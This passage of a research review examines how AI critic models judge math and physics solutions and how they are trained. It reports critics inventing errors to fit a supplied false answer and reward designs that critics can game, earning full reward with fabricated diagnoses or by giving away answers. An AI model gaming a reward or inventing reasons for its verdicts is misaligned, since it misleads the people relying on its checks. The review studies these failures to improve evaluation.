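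Critics located errors somewhat better when they had the answer. Some of the improvement came from rejecting more solutions, which creates more chances to name the right step by luck, but some remained after Yeadon and colleagues corrected for this. However, many of the extra rejections blamed a step after the first error. The share of flawed solutions that critics missed fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, while the share in which they blamed too late a step rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. Critics may have worked backwards from the wrong answer until they found something to blame, but the experiment can't confirm this.

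A critic that monitors a solver while it works has no final answer to check. When critics saw one step at a time, with later steps hidden, their average balanced accuracy was 61.4% and exact localisation was 19.6%, both lower than in the blind condition. The comparison is not quite fair, because a critic that judges every step separately has more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Swapping the certified answer

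The wrong-answer solutions differ from the flawed correct-answer solutions in more than their answers. For example, their errors may be more serious or easier to see. To isolate the effect of the answer, Yeadon and colleagues left each solution unchanged and varied only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. They tested seven critics, leaving out Kimi K3 because its provider doesn't let users turn off random variation in its output.

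The first swap used flawed solutions with wrong answers. In the rectangle example, this would be the solution that gives 20 for the 4 by 6 rectangle:

1. The critic judges the solution after learning that the correct answer is 24.
2. It judges the same solution again after learning, falsely, that the correct answer is 20.
3. The researchers compare how often it rejects the solution in each case.

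On the 82 solutions from which the team could extract a usable answer, critics' rejection rate was 65.9 percentage points lower when they were told the solution's wrong answer was correct than when they were given the true answer. The rate was also 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer, so the false answer made them worse at catching wrong solutions than they were without one.

The second swap paired valid solutions with false answers. For example, the critic might see a solution that correctly multiplies 4 by 6 but be told that the answer is 20. To make the false answers realistic, the team took each one from another solver's failed attempt at the same question, which limited the test to 50 of the 130 valid solutions. The critic's rejection rate rose by 58.0 points.

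| Critic | Flawed solution, own wrong answer certified: change from true answer | Same, change from blind | Valid solution, wrong answer certified: change from true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
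| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |

*Changes in the share of solutions rejected, in percentage points.*

Performing well without a supplied answer did not protect critics from being misled by a wrong one. Claude Fable 5 rejected 83.3% of the flawed solutions when it had no supplied answer, but only 19.2% when it was told that their wrong answers were correct. That was lower than any other critic's rate without a supplied answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate changed least because it rejected nearly every solution in both conditions.

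The critics' explanations changed along with their verdicts. In 177 cases, a critic without a supplied answer had correctly identified the faulty step in a flawed solution. Critics accepted only two of those solutions when the true answer was certified as correct, but 98 (55.4%) when the solution's own wrong answer was certified instead. On the valid solutions, certifying a false answer led to 199 new rejections, of which 165 (82.9%) blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. The study had labelled those steps as sound, so the critics had invented errors to explain the disagreement.

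The swaps are better evidence than the result on the 24 correct-answer solutions. That group is small, the lead author decided most of its labels, and few of its errors undermined the argument for the answer. The first swap depends mainly on knowing that the final answers are wrong, which is much easier to establish than where an error occurs. The second swap assumes that the 50 valid solutions contain no overlooked mistakes, and Claude Fable 5 gave usable verdicts on only 38 of them. Leaving that critic out changes the average effects very little. All the evidence comes from physics questions and a chosen group of critics, so another critic could respond less strongly.

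### When trusting a certified answer is reasonable

A critic that believes a certificate has good reason to act on it. If the correct answer is 24 and the solution gives 20, it must contain an error, even if the critic can't find it. In the Durham collection, 45% of all solutions were flawed, but only 16% of those with correct answers were, so a critic should also be more willing to accept a solution when it knows the answer is correct. Yeadon and colleagues make a similar point and don't call the critics' behaviour irrational.

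The way critics treated individual steps is harder to defend. A false equation is still false when the final answer is correct, so a critic that has found one should keep objecting to it. Similarly, a critic that can't find the error in a solution with the "wrong" answer should say so instead of blaming a sound step. The response format may have contributed to this, because it asked for a step number with every reported error and had no option for an error whose location was unknown.

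A test with certified answers measures both how well a critic checks arguments and how well it checks answers. Someone who sees a balanced accuracy of 79.6% might expect the critic to be that good at checking arguments, when much of the score comes from checking answers. Yeadon and colleagues recommend that tests include a blind condition and report results separately for flawed solutions with correct answers. They also suggest swapping the answer as an easy check on any critic, since a verdict that changes with the answer can't be based on the reasoning alone.

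False certificates also occur by accident, because benchmarks contain wrong reference answers. A critic that trusts a wrong reference answer faces the same situation as in the first swap when the solver gives that same answer, and as in the second swap when the solver is right. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising a model for scores on flawed benchmarks can reinforce incorrect behaviour and penalise correct reasoning.

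### False references in other tasks

An earlier Durham study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), found a similar effect in marking. Five models marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions, and all five did worse with a false reference solution than with none. GPT-5.2's average error, as a share of the marks available, was 13.1% with no reference solution, 8.3% with a correct one, and 38.1% with a false one that, for example, had the wrong sign or was out by a factor of ten.

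The models deferred to the solution partly because the prompt instructed them to mark strictly and by comparison with it. When the solution was false, their marks were badly wrong, but they kept much of their ability to rank answers. The correlation between their combined marks and the human marks was 0.77 with a false solution, compared with 0.85 with no solution.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) reports the same kind of dependence in a different task, where judges check the values that AI agents pass to software tools. When the researchers changed only the value named in the reference, judges became less likely to accept correct values they had previously accepted, and acceptance fell by 11 to 54 percentage points on two benchmarks.

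Models don't always defer to the answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference provided. On science questions, GPT-4o followed the original references 98.5% of the time but randomly swapped ones only 49.8% of the time. It often rejected an answer that matched the false reference exactly. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched what a judge already believed. GPT-5 followed the original references 97.6% of the time and the swapped ones 95.3%.

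A judge may reject a false reference when it is confident of the right answer, which would reconcile these results. GPT-4o is probably confident about basic science facts, but few critics can be confident of the answer to a very hard physics question. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 must have learned many of the same facts and still followed the false references. Newer models may be better at following instructions, which would make them rely more on a reference even when it is wrong.

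### Judging by a conclusion nobody supplied

A strong critic that isn't given the answer can still solve the problem itself and judge a solution by whether its answer matches. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with solutions that have valid answers but defective reasoning. They took correct solutions, mostly to grade-school and competition problems, and removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, replaced the argument with a circular one, or deleted from the problem a fact the solution needed.

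Nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They correctly judged at least 90.5% of the valid solutions and at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. They did worse on flawed solutions with correct answers, where Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 83.4%, GPT-5 scored 51.6% and the older o1 scored 25.2%.

One problem concerned a collection of 60 toy vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution based its answer of 20 trucks on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with an equation it didn't contain and dismissing the invented principle as a matter of style. Naik and colleagues saw small critic models fill gaps in olympiad proofs in much the same way.

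To test whether the answer caused the leniency, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and raised the final answer by one. They then reran the original solutions, replacing the model's internal activity at the answer with the activity the wrong answer had produced. This changed the verdict in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, so many of the acceptances depended on the correct answer. The result doesn't show that the models would have detected the original flaw without the correct answer, because a wrong final answer is itself a new reason to reject the solution.

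Some of the low scores may also reflect disagreement about what counts as an error. All the models did poorly at detecting missing steps, and people were close to chance. In a grade-school problem, a reader may fairly regard an omitted step as obvious. Circular solutions are clearer failures, and the models recognised most of them.

### References in proof grading

Proof grading offers the best case for giving critics reference material. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) introduces ProofBench, a test built from 145 competition problems and 435 proofs written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from a correct solution, but they could depart from the scheme when a proof took a different valid route.

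The researchers then had models grade the proofs with different amounts of help. The table gives the average distance from the experts' score, in points:

| Model | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
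| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Every model did better with help, and most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. Once a model had the scheme, adding the reference solution helped only o3.

ProofGrader, the team's best system, gives o3 both documents, runs it five times and takes the median score. Its average error was 0.926 points, and it was within one point of the experts on 77.7% of proofs. When two experts graded the same proof, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader's error was lower, at 0.43 points, on proofs from two weaker solvers, largely because about 70% of those proofs deserved zero.

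The reference solution and marking scheme mattered most on weak proofs. Without them, o3 scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points higher. It graded one proof for a Putnam problem as essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With them, it detected that a key inequality in the proof fails for some values and gave it 1 point. Of the 20 proofs whose scores differed most, 16 combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

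A better grader can also choose better proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and asked several graders to pick the best. ProofGrader's choices had an average expert score of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. Perfect selection would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between that grader and perfect selection. The gain can't be attributed entirely to reference material, because ProofGrader also used a finer scale and repeated runs. But among graders that used the full scale, those with a marking scheme did better than the one with no help.

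o3 matches the experts closely partly because it shares their marking scheme. With a newly generated scheme, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16, or to 1.20 if o3 had written the scheme itself. Roughly 70% of the improvement over the baseline error of 1.68 therefore remained.

These results are compatible with the Durham ones because a marking scheme lists what a proof has to establish, not just the answer. This gives the critic something to look for even when the conclusion is right or the problem only asks for a proof. *RefGrader* (2025) also found that comparing proofs with reference solutions in several stages produced substantially better grading than a single reading without them.

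Even so, a critic can match a proof to a marking scheme superficially, much as it can match one to a supplied answer. ProofGrader sometimes gave high scores to proofs that had the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. Its prompt described the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution" and put mathematical validity first, which should help with unusual proofs. But Ma and colleagues didn't test ProofGrader with a deliberately false reference solution or marking scheme, so it is unknown whether one would distort its scores.

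Reference solutions also help create training data, but they are rarely available for new work. Ospanov and colleagues' olympiad grader needs both a reference solution and a marking scheme. They note that reviewers of new theorems have neither, and that writing a good scheme without a solution remains an open problem. The blind scores in the Durham study and the "no help" column from ProofBench are therefore more relevant to someone checking a new theorem.

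## Training a critic from written critiques

Supervised fine-tuning needs thousands of good critiques. Few experts can write them for advanced mathematics, so developers usually have models do it. But a model that is not yet a good critic approves flawed steps, invents errors and gives false reasons, and a critic trained to imitate it would learn these faults too. Two methods from 2025, SCRIT and DeepCritic, try to avoid this by giving the model extra information while it writes the training critiques, such as a correct solution or an expert's labels. They then discard the critiques that fail a check. The quality of the remaining critiques depends largely on which faults the check can detect.

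### SCRIT: critiquing with a reference solution

SCRIT is the method that Tang and colleagues introduced. A single model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes the critiques, checks them and trains on those that pass. When the team simply asked this model to critique a solution, it often approved wrong steps without examining them, which they call "rubber-stamping". They therefore had it study a correct solution first:

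1. Seven other models each solve about 452,000 problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. The team keeps the problems that have at least one right and one wrong final answer.
2. The critic model reads a solution with the right answer and notes the key concepts, the necessary steps and the likely pitfalls.
3. It critiques a different solution to the same problem step by step, stops at the first error it finds, and gives a verdict.
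4. It writes a corrected solution, keeping the original steps up to the error.
5. The same model reads the corrected solution without the reference and looks for errors. If it finds any, the team discards the critique.
6. The model trains on the remaining critiques with the references removed, so that it learns to critique a solution without one.

In step 5, the model judges the whole correction instead of simply comparing final answers. About 342,000 of 665,000 critiques passed (51.4%). The pass rate was 91.8% for grade-school problems from GSM8K but only 27.1% for olympiad problems. The team trained the critic on 170,000 of the critiques that passed, split evenly between solutions with right and wrong answers.

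| Test | Before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting wrong solutions | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Correcting a mix of right and wrong solutions | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Correcting the untrained model's own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |
| Identifying the error (F1) | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

Average accuracy on the three correction tests rose from 53.0% to 58.3%, a relative gain of 10.0%. Error identification improved by 7.2 points, a relative gain of 19.0%. The correction tests measure how many final answers are right, so a critic could also score higher on them by getting better at solving problems. On the mixed solutions, nearly two-thirds of the gain came from one of the eight question sets, and the trained critic did slightly worse on three of the others.

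The F1 scores are not comparable with ordinary ProcessBench scores, because Tang and colleagues also required the critic to correct the error and accepted its choice of step if it was next to the labelled one. They added the correction requirement after finding that some critics named the right step without understanding the error. In a problem about handshakes, for example, a critic rejected the same step as the human annotator, but its corrected answer was 22 instead of 12.

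Most of the improvement depended on the reference solution. Training raised F1 from 37.8 to 45.1 when the critiques were written with a reference solution, but only to 38.7 when critiques of the same problems and solutions were written without one. The team also trained critics on correct solutions with errors inserted. These critics were worse at correction than the untrained model, probably because the inserted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips and confused variables.

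In a smaller experiment with 10,000 critiques, removing the check on corrections lowered F1 from 40.2 to 37.2, slightly below the untrained model's score. Without the check, the training data included critiques that marked every intermediate step correct and the last one wrong because its result differed from the reference answer. A critic trained on these learns to compare answers, which it can't do without a reference answer.

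### What the check lets through

The check examines the correction but not the diagnosis. Because the model has already seen a correct solution, it can write a good correction without understanding what went wrong. In the x² = 3x example, the critique that rejects step 2 for the wrong reason would pass if the model then solved the problem correctly:

> **Critique.** Step 2 is wrong because dividing by x is not allowed when x is negative. **Correction.** The equation becomes x(x − 3) = 0, so x is 0 or 3.

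The correction is right, so the critique would pass the check and the critic would train on a false rule about negative numbers. The check would also accept a critique that identifies the wrong step as the error and then solves the problem correctly. It would accept a critique that reports a nonexistent error in a valid solution and "corrects" it by rewording a sound step, because it doesn't compare the critique's verdict with whether the solution is known to be correct.

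Some faulty corrections probably pass too, because the model checking them is the same one that tends to approve work uncritically. The references can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues chose them by final answer, so a reference may contain bad reasoning. The answers also came from a model, and when people checked them for 100 problems, about 85% were correct. The higher F1 after training suggests that many of the critiques that passed were useful, but it doesn't show how many contained a false diagnosis.

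### DeepCritic: a second critique of every step

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used expert labels instead of reference solutions. They wanted to fix a different weakness of model-written critiques, which often repeat a step's reasoning and then approve it. They took solutions from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset in which people labelled each step, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique them one step at a time.

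The model then wrote a second critique of each step. It could check the step by another method, such as trying specific numbers instead of repeating the algebra, or look for mistakes in the first critique. The team kept a solution only if the second critiques agreed with the human labels on every step. Finally, the model merged each pair of critiques into one long critique with an initial check, a reconsideration and a final judgement. This produced about 4,500 critiques of whole solutions, which the team used to fine-tune a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

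The second critique changed few judgements in the final training set, because the first was already right about 95% of the steps. But the first critique had mistakenly approved 565 (14%) of the 4,100 wrong steps, and the second reversed those approvals. These examples show the critic how to correct an initial misjudgement.

Agreement with a label is weak evidence that a critique is sound, especially because the team generated 16 second critiques per step and picked one that agreed. A model with only a 20% chance of judging a step correctly would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once in 16 independent attempts. The label also doesn't include the reason for the error, so checking a critique against it can't detect a false explanation.

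In the second stage, the team used reinforcement learning, rewarding the critic when it identified the first wrong step or accepted a correct solution. One version trained on 40,700 examples with human labels, and the other on 14,200 examples with labels estimated by sampling.

### Estimating step labels by sampling

*StepWiser* (2025) describes labelling every step by hand as generally infeasible for larger, harder collections. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, proposed a substitute that needs only the final answer. A model called a *completer* continues the solution several times from the end of a given step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the reference answer:

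> **Hard label** = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer, otherwise 0
>
> **Soft label** = continuations that reach the reference answer ÷ all continuations

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. The answer is 33, but a solver gets 37. The counts in this invented example come from eight continuations after each step:

| Step | Continuations reaching 33 | Soft label | Hard label |
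|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 25 multiples of 4. | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2. There are 16 multiples of 6. | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3. Numbers divisible by both are multiples of 24, and there are 4 of them. | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4. The total is 25 + 16 − 4 = 37. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 3 is false, because 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6. There are eight multiples of 12, so the correct total is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. The completer corrected the mistake in two continuations, so the hard label for step 3 is 1 and the first error appears to be at step 4.

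A sound step can also be labeled as an error. If the completer rarely solves problems of this kind, all eight continuations from step 2 could fail. Some false steps, such as the perimeter formula in the rectangle problem, never appear.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared sampled labels with the human labels in ProcessBench, using four open models as completers. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems the completer seldom solved. With the more capable Qwen completer, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, as expected if it often recovered from errors. A stronger completer can therefore produce fewer labels that are too early but more that are too late.

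Requiring more continuations to succeed doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, a threshold of one half would correctly reject step 3, but it would also reject sound steps whenever the rest of the problem is hard. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried higher thresholds and got worse results. They also trained process reward models on three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench:

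| Source of the labels | Solutions | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Sampled labels gave the best results on grade-school problems and the worst on the hardest ones, where critics most need improvement. The sampled labels and the model's judgements agreed on the location of the error in about 40% of the solutions. Training on only those solutions worked about as well as training on all the model's judgements.

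Ding and colleagues instead adjusted each soft label for the completer's ability. If a completer solves a problem from the start 25% of the time and succeeds in two of eight continuations after a step, the step has not made success less likely, so its label becomes 1. They also treated labels just before the apparent error as uncertain and selected problems the completer could usually solve. Together, these changes raised a process reward model's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1.

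Sampling eight continuations per step takes a lot of compute, since a 16-step solution needs 128. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reduces this to about 32 with a binary search, which tests a middle step and then searches only the half that should contain the first error. But if the completer recovers from an error in the first half, the search moves to the wrong half.

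For DeepCritic, Yang and colleagues used a stricter rule to avoid doubtful labels. They marked a step as the first error only if every continuation from that step onwards failed and more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. They would have discarded the example about multiples, because only two of eight continuations succeeded after step 3. If five had succeeded, they would have wrongly marked step 4 as the first error.

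### What each stage of DeepCritic added

The table shows average F1 on six test sets, including the four in ProcessBench, and the separate rates on OlympiadBench:

| Critic | Average F1 | OlympiadBench: first error found | OlympiadBench: valid solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 34.1 | 15.0% | 86.4% |
| After fine-tuning on 4,500 critiques | 54.1 | 32.8% | 76.7% |
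| After reinforcement learning on sampled labels | 63.5 | 49.8% | 68.4% |
| After reinforcement learning on human labels | 67.1 | 52.3% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which wrote the critiques | 54.6 | 26.9% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 43.6% | 79.9% |

Fine-tuning on the written critiques added 20 points, so the small critic matched the model that wrote them, which was ten times larger. Reinforcement learning then added 9.4 points with sampled labels or 13.0 with human labels. The human-labelled set was nearly three times as large, so better labels may not explain the whole difference. The results also don't show how well reinforcement learning would have worked without the critiques.

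DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size built for long reasoning, scored 63.4 without special training as a critic. Much of DeepCritic's benefit may therefore come from teaching the model to reason at length before judging a step. All these models, including GPT-4o, which scored 58.2, are old by current standards, so the results are better evidence about the training method than about what a critic can now achieve.

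Training also made the critic stricter on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, it found more than three times as many first errors after training as before, but accepted fewer valid solutions. On GSM8K, both rates improved, and the version trained on human labels accepted 94.3% of valid solutions, up from 82.4%.

The trained critic's feedback was more useful to a solver than the untrained 7B model's. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct revised its answers to 500 MATH problems using the untrained model's critiques, its accuracy fell from 77.0% to 76.2%. With the trained critic's critiques, it rose to 82.0%. Some of this gain could come simply from better decisions about which answers to revise.

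The explanations still contain mistakes, even in the examples Yang and colleagues chose to illustrate the method. One problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solver calls the first integer x, writes the sum as 4x + 12 = y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model approves this step. The trained critic wrongly rejects it as too strong, saying that y only has to be even.

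The solver's claim is true. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3, and since x is even, k must be odd. Then y leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so both y − 2 and y + 2 are divisible by 4. In the smallest case, y is 6, which gives 4 and 8. The critic could fairly have objected that the solver skipped this argument, but it gave a false reason instead. The paper presents this step as the error, so a test that checks only the step number would give the critic full credit.

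In the other published example, the critic approves a false rule about remainders after division by 5. According to the rule, multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². When n is 0, the product is 2, but the remainder of 2² is 4. Two examples can't show how often such mistakes occur, but a check of only whether the critic named the expected step would miss both.

### Critique fine-tuning trains solvers

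Some researchers train models on critiques to improve their problem solving rather than to produce a critic. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o critique 50,000 answers to questions from educational websites, then trained models to reproduce the critiques. To test for improvement, they had the models solve problems directly, without writing a critique first.

After critique fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% after training on GPT-4o's own solutions. But when Wang and colleagues asked the trained model to critique its answers and try again, it did slightly worse than when it answered once. One problem involved choosing one of four bowls and one of four glasses, which allows 16 pairings. The model approved a solution that found only one pairing and rejected another that correctly found 16. Improved problem solving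 after critique fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model has become a better critic.

The training can also have side effects. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, applied critique fine-tuning to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that its score on an instruction-following test fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. The model also began ending ordinary answers with a verdict such as "Conclusion: right". Wang and colleagues saw a small improvement on the same test, but their starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had less of that ability to lose.

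### How accurate the critiques are

Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%, including missed errors, rejections of correct steps and imprecise explanations. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. One critique called a solution "on the right track" and made essentially the same argument as the solution, but then concluded that it was wrong.

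The inspection could miss errors. One solution used the quadratic formula to find the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5, and GPT-4o wrongly approved it. Wang and colleagues point out a mistake in the last simplification, but an earlier step gives 4ac as 238 when it is 192.64. GPT-4o repeated the wrong number, and so does the researchers' corrected analysis.

A detailed critique can still be wrong. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b rate 20,000 critiques from their training data for informativeness and specificity. Of the critiques of wrong answers, 93.7% scored at least 4 out of 5 on both scales, compared with 70.8% of those of right answers. These ratings can identify vague critiques, but a confident false diagnosis could also score highly.

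A solver can still learn from inaccurate critiques. Wang and colleagues' model averaged 52.0% after training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, compared with 40.4% after training on answers that GPT-4o had judged correct. Inaccurate critiques are a greater risk when training a critic, because it learns to write similar critiques and may reproduce their mistakes.

### Relevant, generic and irrelevant critiques

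A model could also improve by seeing more text or better answers, without using the content of the critiques. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested this while training a solver to revise its answers. The solver was given a problem, its own answer and a critique, and learned to reproduce a better answer written by a stronger model. They trained three versions on about 10,000 problems, changing only the critiques, and repeated the training three times for each.

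| Critique shown during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the solver's answer | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 85.5% |
| The same generic message every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% | 85.7% |
| Taken from an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 85.6% |

The generic message contained only a statement that the answer was incorrect and a request for a corrected solution. On the three harder tests, relevant critiques worked better than this message and irrelevant ones worked worse. The type of feedback made no meaningful difference on GSM8K, where the untrained solver already scored 85.3%.

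The gap between relevant and irrelevant critiques was clearest on AMC23, but that test has only 40 problems, so the gap amounts to about five correct answers. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, it is fewer than two. The irrelevant critiques were also much more obviously wrong than a typical bad critique, which discusses the right problem but misidentifies the error. The experiment shows that a solver can learn from the content of critiques, but it doesn't measure how much harm subtler misdiagnoses do, or how they affect a model learning to write critiques itself.

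## Training a critic by reward

A critic trained on written critiques learns to imitate them, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score the critic's own critiques rather than good examples to copy. But the critic learns to write whatever earns the reward, which a mathematician may not consider good criticism.

Developers have rewarded critics for giving the right verdict, for helping a solver revise its answer successfully, and for writing an explanation that passes a check. Under each of these rewards, a critic can make certain mistakes without being penalized.

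### Rewarding the verdict

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems, mostly from olympiads and team selection tests, and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap got 0. The critic read each proof, wrote an analysis and gave its own score:

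> Score reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

The critic also had to follow a set format, or it earned nothing.

This reward depends on the score alone. Take the earlier solution to x² = 3x, which divides by x in step 2 and so loses the solution x = 0. An expert would probably score it 0. Four invented critiques would then earn these rewards:

| Critique | Critic's score | Score reward |
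|---|---|---|
| "Step 2 loses the solution x = 0, so the answer is incomplete." | 0 | 1 |
| "Step 3 is wrong because 3² is 6." | 0 | 1 |
| "Step 2 loses the solution x = 0, which is a minor omission." | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Every step is correct." | 1 | 0 |

The critique that claims 3² is 6 earns full marks for an invented error, more than a critique that finds the lost solution but underrates its importance. Shao and colleagues warn that a critic can earn full reward on flawed proofs while reporting issues that don't exist.

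The score reward gives the critic some indirect incentive to explain its verdicts accurately, because a critic that invented errors at random would also reject valid proofs and lose reward on those. But the critic loses no reward for inventing an error when it can tell that a proof is bad in some other way, perhaps because the proof resembles other failed proofs. On a valid proof, the critic earns full reward by approving it, whether or not it checked anything.

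### Rewarding only the last verdict

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) used a reward that covers even less of the critique. They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to solve mathematics problems and to add a short critique and a "correct" or "incorrect" label after each of its own steps. The *consistency reward* was 1 if the label on the final answer matched whether that answer was right, and 0 otherwise. The model could therefore mislabel every earlier step and still receive the full reward. The team expected the labels on earlier steps to improve anyway, much as rewards for correct answers tend to improve the reasoning that leads to them.

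The table compares models trained with and without this reward, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems:

| | Without consistency reward | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers the model flagged as wrong | 11% | 21% |
| Final answers that were wrong | 35% | 29% |
| Catch rate, final answers | 21.2% | 42.6% |
| Valid-acceptance rate, final answers | 95.7% | 89.8% |
| Steps the model flagged as wrong | 11% | 23% |
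| Steps that GPT-5-mini labelled wrong | 19% | 19% |
| Catch rate, steps | 31.6% | 57.3% |
| Valid-acceptance rate, steps | 93.9% | 85.1% |

The shares of wrong answers differ because each model judged its own solutions. The reward roughly doubled both the share of work the model flagged as wrong and the share of wrong final answers it caught, but it also increased false alarms.

The model flagged 23% of steps when about 19% were wrong, and Xu and colleagues treat this as a sign that it had not learned to exploit the reward. Similar totals are weak evidence, because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out. By GPT-5-mini's labels, only 49% of the steps the model flagged were wrong, down from 57% without the consistency reward.

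GPT-5-mini's labels are also uncertain. On the AIME24 problems, from an American competition with numerical answers, GPT-5-mini labelled 19.2% of the steps as wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 10.1% as wrong. The trained model flagged 24.3%, so if Claude's labels are right, it flagged more than twice as many steps as it should have. The trained model also missed some plain errors, such as a step in a physics solution that converted 3 megaparsecs into 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million.

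The team then used the model's step labels to reward its problem solving. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. Xu and colleagues concluded that this was not a reliable gain.

### Rewarding a successful revision

A critic can become much better at judging whether answers are correct without becoming much more useful to a solver. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. Its accuracy in judging answers to AIME25 problems rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the solver got 15.0% of its answers right after revising them with the trained critic's critiques, compared with 14.5% using the untrained model's critiques and 14.4% before any revision. The trained critic often reached the right verdict through shallow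 or faulty reasoning, and its advice was vague or merely restated the problem.

The team therefore added a reward for successful revision:

1. The solver attempts a problem, and a program checks its final answer against the reference answer.
2. The critic analyses the solution, gives a verdict and suggests improvements.
3. If the critic correctly rejects a wrong answer, the solver writes eight revised solutions based on the suggestions.
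4. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict, plus the share of the eight revisions that reach the right answer.

The critic receives a reward of 1.75 if six of the eight revisions succeed, 1 if it accepts a right answer, and 0 if its verdict is wrong. Because sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, the team rewarded only verdicts for the first 600 training steps and added the revision reward for the last 300.

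A critic can earn the maximum reward of 2 with a false diagnosis if its advice leads the solver to the correct answer. For example, it could reject the x² = 3x solution by citing a false rule about negative numbers, but its advice to factor would still lead the solver to both answers. SCRIT's check on corrections has the same weakness. A critic could also solve the problem itself and give away the answer. The team removed fine-tuning examples that risked revealing a solution, but the reward does not penalize a critic for revealing one.

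This reward also favours rejection when the critic is unsure. Suppose the critic thinks there is a probability p that the answer is wrong, and expects a share q of the revisions to succeed:

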